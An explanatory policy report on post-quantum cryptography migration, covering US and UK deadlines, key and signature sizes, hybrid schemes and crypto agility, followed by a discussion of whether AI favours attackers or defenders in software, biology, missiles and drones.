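Organisations still have reason to move quickly to the new standards, even though an AI system has just made people slightly less sure of them. Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer in the review group, explained in an interview relayed by Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* that organisations that stop will stay on RSA and similar methods, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. That known weakness is worse than a possible future weakness in the new standards.

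### Deadlines for replacing the old schemes

The main American deadlines come from a June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026). It covers civilian agencies' high-value and high-impact systems, where a breach would do the most damage. The White House budget office's instructions for carrying out the order, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), add a final phase for everything else.

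| Date | What US government bodies must do |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Buy only quantum-resistant products for national security systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Switch the most important civilian systems to post-quantum key agreement |
| 31 December 2031 | Switch the same systems to post-quantum signatures |
| 2035 | Switch the remaining systems |

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) says the order moved the deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030, but the order's own dates apply only to the most important systems. National security systems have a separate timetable, which ends in 2035, according to Mondaq. The British government wants large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and finish the transition by 2035, according to *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Infosecurity Magazine).

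Replacing key agreement takes priority over replacing signatures because an attacker who breaks a key agreement in 2040 can read messages recorded in 2029, while forging a signature in 2040 helps only if someone still trusts the old scheme. The exception is the signature check built into a device at the factory to decide what software it will accept. Owners often can't change this check, so they may have to replace the whole device.

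Few organisations seem close to ready for post-quantum cryptography. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) quotes the head of the security company Artemis, who said that 95% of the certificates it sees among its customers still use 2,048-bit RSA and none are post-quantum. Artemis sells security products, and its customers may not be typical. Government testing is also a bottleneck. A NIST official told CyberScoop that the agency's testing queue would be in much better shape if it hadn't lost staff.

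### Larger keys, hybrids and replaceable algorithms

Post-quantum schemes mostly cost more in data. These are the sizes for some common choices:

| Scheme | Purpose | Bytes sent |
|---|---|---|
| X25519 (older method) | Key agreement | 64 |
| ML-KEM-768 | Key agreement | 2,272 |
| ML-KEM-768 with X25519 | Key agreement | 2,336 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | Key agreement | 3,136 |
| ECDSA (older method) | One signature | 64 |
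| ML-DSA, smallest version | One signature | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA, largest version | One signature | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA | One signature | 7,856 to 49,856 |

A few extra kilobytes hardly matter when someone loads a web page full of pictures, but they are a much greater burden for a battery-powered sensor that sends 20 bytes an hour. The NSA requires the largest versions of both lattice standards for national security systems, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. A larger key leaves a margin if someone improves an attack, but it doesn't help if the scheme is broken completely.

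A hybrid scheme, the kind of combination the review group recommends, protects against the collapse of one of its two methods. For key agreement, the two computers run both methods and mix the resulting secrets into one key. For signatures, the receiver checks two signatures and rejects the message if either fails. Adding X25519 to ML-KEM-768 increases the data exchanged by only 3%. The larger drawback is complexity, because engineers have to build, test and maintain both methods and the code that joins them. Vought calls hybrids "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and leaves the choice to each agency.

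Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real internet connections in 2019, always in a hybrid with X25519. When Castryck and Decru broke SIKE three years later, X25519 still protected those connections, so anyone who had recorded them still couldn't read them.

The usual hybrid wouldn't help in the same way against Anthropic's lattice attack, because a quantum computer large enough to run that attack could also break X25519. Protecting against a quantum attack on lattices requires a second post-quantum scheme based on different mathematics. SLH-DSA is already available as such a scheme for signatures. *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the official non-lattice backup for key agreement is still unfinished. NIST's chosen scheme, HQC, also needs several times as much data as ML-KEM.

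The third kind of insurance is cryptographic agility, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes as the ability to replace algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. An administrator should be able to change the algorithm in a settings file without waiting for a new version of the software. Agility requires an inventory of everywhere an organisation uses cryptography, and devices with enough spare memory and processing power for an algorithm nobody has designed yet. But if two computers can negotiate which algorithm to use, an attacker may be able to make them choose a weak one, so administrators have to switch off the old algorithms.

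Agility is expensive up front, but it addresses the main reason cryptography favours attackers. If an organisation can replace a broken scheme in weeks instead of years, it can respond to a new attack much as Mozilla responds to a browser flaw. But messages recorded before the change stay exposed.

### Defences that need factories

Countermeasures against a biological weapon take far longer to develop and distribute than a software update. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised it in December, after trials on about 30,000 people. Making enough for most of the world took much longer. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved at most two days out of 11 months.

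Attackers also have to test and produce what they design, which is why so many biological weapons programmes fell short of expectations. But they can skip the safety trials that a vaccine maker has to run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology, and says that AI may increase that advantage. Pilz and colleagues write that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. If they are right, a lead in AI protects a country less well in biology than in software.

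Some defences work even when the defender doesn't know what the attacker has found. Good masks and cleaner indoor air reduce the spread of almost any airborne germ, and a government can buy them in advance. They do little against poisoned food, so they limit the attacker's options but don't eliminate them.

Pilz and colleagues cite Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that missiles probably favour offence as investment grows. An interceptor stops at most one missile, whereas one software repair can stop every attack that relies on the flaw it fixes. A defence that destroys 90% of incoming missiles lets through one out of ten, but 100 out of 1,000. Scaling up both sides therefore never lets the defender close nearly every gap.

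It is harder to predict whether attackers or defenders will gain more with small drones. In Ukraine, each side learned to jam the other's radio-controlled drones, and both then began flying drones guided by a thin optical fibre, which jamming can't affect. Both sides could test a new idea within days, so neither kept an advantage for long. If AI makes new ideas easier to find, that cycle should speed up, and the side that can manufacture and distribute each change faster would gain more.

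### Speed of repair, number of flaws and who searches first

A head start helps defenders only if they can finish their repairs before it runs out. If defenders get a new model four months before attackers do, and both sides need the same time to find a given flaw with it, defenders have four months to repair that flaw before attackers find it.

| What needs repair | Time until users have the repair | Time exposed |
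|---|---|---|
| A browser that updates itself | 2 months | None |
| Business software that customers update once a year | 12 months | 8 months |
| Factory equipment that can't be updated | 10 years, until replacement | 9 years 8 months |

For the factory equipment it barely matters who searches first, and money spent on replacing devices sooner will do more good than another search.

The more flaws defenders have to repair, the more of their head start they use up. A team with 20 flaws can finish in four months, but a team with 2,000 may not, especially if its programmers keep adding new ones. Searching each change before release is more useful than searching old code, because a flaw that never reaches users does not have to be repaired after release.

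Given these conditions, defenders should gain more in well-funded software with automatic updates and in new cryptographic designs that nobody has adopted yet. Attackers are likely to do better against neglected devices, recorded messages and people whose protection would require a new medicine. The danger is probably greatest in the next few years, when AI can find a large share of the flaws in old systems but their owners have not finished repairing them.
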